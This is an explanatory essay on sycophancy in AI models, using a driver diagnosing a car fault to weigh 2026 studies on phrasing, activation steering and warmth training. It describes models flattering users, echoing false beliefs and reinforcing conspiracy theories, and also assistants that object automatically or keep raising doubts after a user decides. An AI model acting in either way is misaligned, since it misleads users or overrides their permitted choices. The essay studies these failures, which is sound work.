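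*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows that newer models do resist some requests for agreement, including ones phrased like the driver's. Parikh gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and had them answer only yes or no. He asked about both options for each decision to cancel out a model's own preference.

Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?" tended to make older models say yes slightly more often and newer ones less often. The rate of yes answers rose 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but fell 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 32 for Claude Fable 5. A driver who adds "right?" today may therefore get a more guarded answer than one who asks a neutral question.

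The guardedness largely disappears with other wording. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on". A model that discounted users' preferences would have agreed less often after both. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request, though his data can't show whether training on similar phrases caused this.

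Even among neutral questions, the rate of yes answers varied with the wording. On average, models said yes to 71% of questions like "Should I go with Luna?", 48% of those asking whether Luna was the better choice, and 31% of those that also named Willow. If the pattern carries over to car repairs, she would do better to ask whether the alternator or a faulty circuit is the more likely cause, rather than "Should I replace the alternator?" The pattern may not carry over, because Parikh's questions had no right answers and a "no" could also be a refusal to choose.

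### Steering a model's internal activity

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. In activation steering, researchers find how these numbers differ between agreeing and disagreeing replies and then push them towards disagreement. If *h* is the list at some point in the model, *v* the difference and α the strength of the push, the model continues with

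*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Steering can greatly reduce agreement. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a reduction in all 30 of its test configurations, in one case from 57.0% to 25.3%. But steering doesn't work everywhere. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure, as its title indicates, and cites earlier work in which steering worked only in a few components in the middle of a model.

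A push can reduce sycophancy even if it isn't derived from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made directions for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". On average, these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built direction in one model and 98% in another. In the second model, though, random directions also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model.

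### Why automatic disagreement is no better

A model can score well on any of these tests by disagreeing more with everyone. Suppose an assistant objects 70% of the time regardless of what it has worked out, and otherwise gives its own judgment, which is right two times in three. It will say "no" to 80% of people who are right and 90% of those who are wrong. Its "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, which barely changes the odds that the person is right. Its rare "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.10, or 2. The agreeable assistant has the reverse pattern, with a nearly worthless "yes" and a useful "no". An assistant that always objected would provide no evidence.

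Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a milder version of this in a real model, Llama-3-8B. Buchan told the model opposite opinions about the same topic on separate occasions and asked whether it agreed. Without steering, it agreed 93% of the time on topics such as cats and dogs, whichever side the user took. Steering cut that agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%.

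Before steering, the model agreed with about 96% of the true statements and fewer than 6% of the false ones. If we use 6% for the false ones, a "yes" multiplied a person's odds of being right by about 16, and a "no" divided them by about 22. After steering, a "yes" multiplied the odds by about 13, and a "no" divided them by only 4. Steering the model towards disagreement therefore mainly made its objections less informative. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them before steering.

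Kelkar and colleagues checked for the same problem and did not find it. With the skeptic or judge direction, their model still gave the right answer on eight true claims and eight false ones. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a model that wrongly rejected 20% of true claims would still judge all eight true claims correctly about 17% of the time.

Objections can also lead people to abandon right answers. Suppose the driver has made three checks and reached odds of 27 to 1, so she should order the part. An automatic objection should lower her odds only to 24 to 1. If she gives it the weight of one of her own checks, her odds fall to 9 to 1 and she pays $20 for a test worth $16. This mistake costs her little because the garage can settle the question. Without such a test, three objections treated this way would lower her to even odds, and she might abandon the right answer.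 Some of the doctors who read misleading advice on rare blood diseases ended up with worse answers than they started with.

### Resisting the user and resisting evidence

A model that keeps its answer when users disagree may also keep it when given good evidence against it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) compared how often models changed their answers to factual questions when a user contradicted them and when a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, did. The contradiction was correct in half of the cases.

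| How often the model adopted the other answer | From the user | From a trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. If these rates applied to the driver's question, and each model's own judgment was right two times in three, a "yes" from Opus 5 would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 1.1 for Sonnet 5. But if she came back from the garage with a result that contradicted the assistant, Opus 5 would be more likely to stick to its first answer and base its later advice on it.

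Instructions and steering against sycophancy caused the same problem within a single model. The more they reduced how much a model followed the user, the more they also reduced how much it followed reliable sources (the correlation was 0.87 in the four leading models tested and 0.90 in two smaller ones). Shapira and colleagues then took the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy in each smaller model and set them to zero. The models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks but accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including corrections of real mistakes.

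The four leading models followed a user's false belief about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, which makes it harder to explain their agreement as an attempt to please. Shapira and colleagues think that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. On this view, the driver's assistant needs to learn how much weight her opinion deserves, and training it to resist her would not teach it that.

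A good test therefore has to include users who are right. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes a benchmark, SycoBench-600, that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from acceptance of genuine corrections. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also counts answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right, and treats changes to a right answer as desirable.

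### How laboratories measure sycophancy

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026) uses an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations. The classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

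We can't use the 9% to work out how much evidence a "yes" from Claude provides, because a classifier that reads only the conversation often can't determine which users are right. If the driver's battery problem were in the sample, the classifier couldn't determine whether the alternator was at fault.

Sycophancy varies between topics, which is a reason to distrust any single score. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that medical sycophancy depended more on the question than on the model. When the user stated a belief in a single message, the odds of sycophancy were about 67 times as high for a question that tended to produce it as for an average question. For a model that tended towards sycophancy, the odds were only 3.2 times as high as for an average model. Naveed and Fain likewise found that how readily their personas gave up factual answers did not necessarily predict how generously they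 judged users' work.

It is unclear whether models are improving. Dubois and colleagues' graders rated GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Parikh found that newer models were more guarded with one phrasing. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024 in how far models' arguments favour the user's side. All three findings could be correct, because a model can drop the flattery and still select mostly supporting arguments, which seem to sway people more than flattery does. The choice of grader also matters, since the two models that graded replies for Dubois and colleagues differed from each other almost as much as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did.

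### Whether people then investigate further

These scores all measure what a model writes, so a lower score does not show that people investigate further. Naveed and Fain, Bo and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann all measured both how sycophantic their assistants were and how people used them, but none showed that people verified more when the assistant was less sycophantic.

Less sycophantic replies could improve people's conclusions without making them search longer, and should even make some people stop sooner. Suppose the odds that the driver is right are 9 to 1, and her assistant never echoes her and is right three times in four. A "yes" from the assistant has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 27 to 1, and she can reasonably order the part without going to the garage. A "no" lowers the odds to 3 to 1, where the garage's test is worth $100. Her average search might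 be no longer than before, but she would search longer when she was less likely to be right. Researchers who measured only the average could wrongly conclude that the better assistant had made no difference.

### Warm replies and independent judgment

Training a model to be friendlier can make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Luc Rocher published a study of this in *Nature* in 2026. Nature's *Friendlier LLMs tell users what they want to hear* reports that a model trained to respond warmly is more likely to give incorrect information and to reinforce belief in conspiracy theories. Such training may change more than the model's tone, perhaps because people who write warmly to one another seldom contradict each other in the same message.

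Other evidence suggests that support and agreement are linked inside models. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) steered what models assumed about the user. In every comparison, the more strongly the researchers pushed a model to assume that the user wanted emotional support, the more it validated the user. Pushing it to assume that the user was right had no consistent effect. A driver who sounds upset about her car might therefore get more validation than one who sounds sure what is wrong with it.

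But validating someone's feelings is different from endorsing a false claim. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive validation of people's personal judgments. The title of another October 2026 paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disputes that empathy is to blame. The paper's sycophancy test asks models about philosophy, politics and research opinions, and counts how often they choose the user's view. This measures deference well, but many of the questions have no agreed answer, so the test is weak evidence of whether an empathetic model would misdiagnose a car.

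Developers could avoid the problem by handling tone separately, as Yazan and colleagues did for their warm chatbot. One model could judge the driver's theory and another could rewrite the verdict in a friendly style. The second model would have to keep the verdict clear, because it could easily turn "I wouldn't order the part yet" into "you're on the right track". A reply can express disagreement warmly: "Three flat batteries in a month is miserable, and you've been careful. I'd still park it for two days before buying anything."

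Disagreeing warmly might also win back some of the approval that Naveed and Fain's objective persona lost.

### When the user wants to stop

The driver may have good reasons to stop that she hasn't mentioned. The garage may be an hour away, or she may need the car tomorrow and be willing to risk $400. She usually knows better than the assistant how much trouble a check or a mistake would cause her. If the odds that she is right are already 27 to 1, another check isn't worth $20 even by the assistant's own estimate. An assistant that kept raising doubts would waste her time and treat her question as a request for supervision.

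Users disagree about what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions of ChatGPT in which some people defend its affirmation, including as a legitimate therapeutic technique, while others complain that a tool that accepts every correction is useless for analysis. The same person could want affirmation after an argument with a friend and a frank opinion about a car.

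As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could give its judgment once, with the most useful check and roughly how much time or money it would take, and then help with whatever she decides. Repeating the objection would add as little evidence as a second "yes". The assistant can also help her order the part without endorsing her diagnosis. Similarly, the judges in *FIGS* do not count a first reply as biased merely because it supplies the text the user asked for.

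The assistant has less reason to defer to her when its earlier agreement led her to misjudge the evidence. If she feels 96% sure because the assistant has twice told her "yes", her wish to stop rests partly on a mistake it helped to cause, and it should tell her that those replies were not checks of her conclusion. It also has less reason to defer when a wrong answer could harm other people. If she were diagnosing a problem with her brakes, her passengers and other drivers would share the risk, and the assistant would have good reason to raise the matter again.
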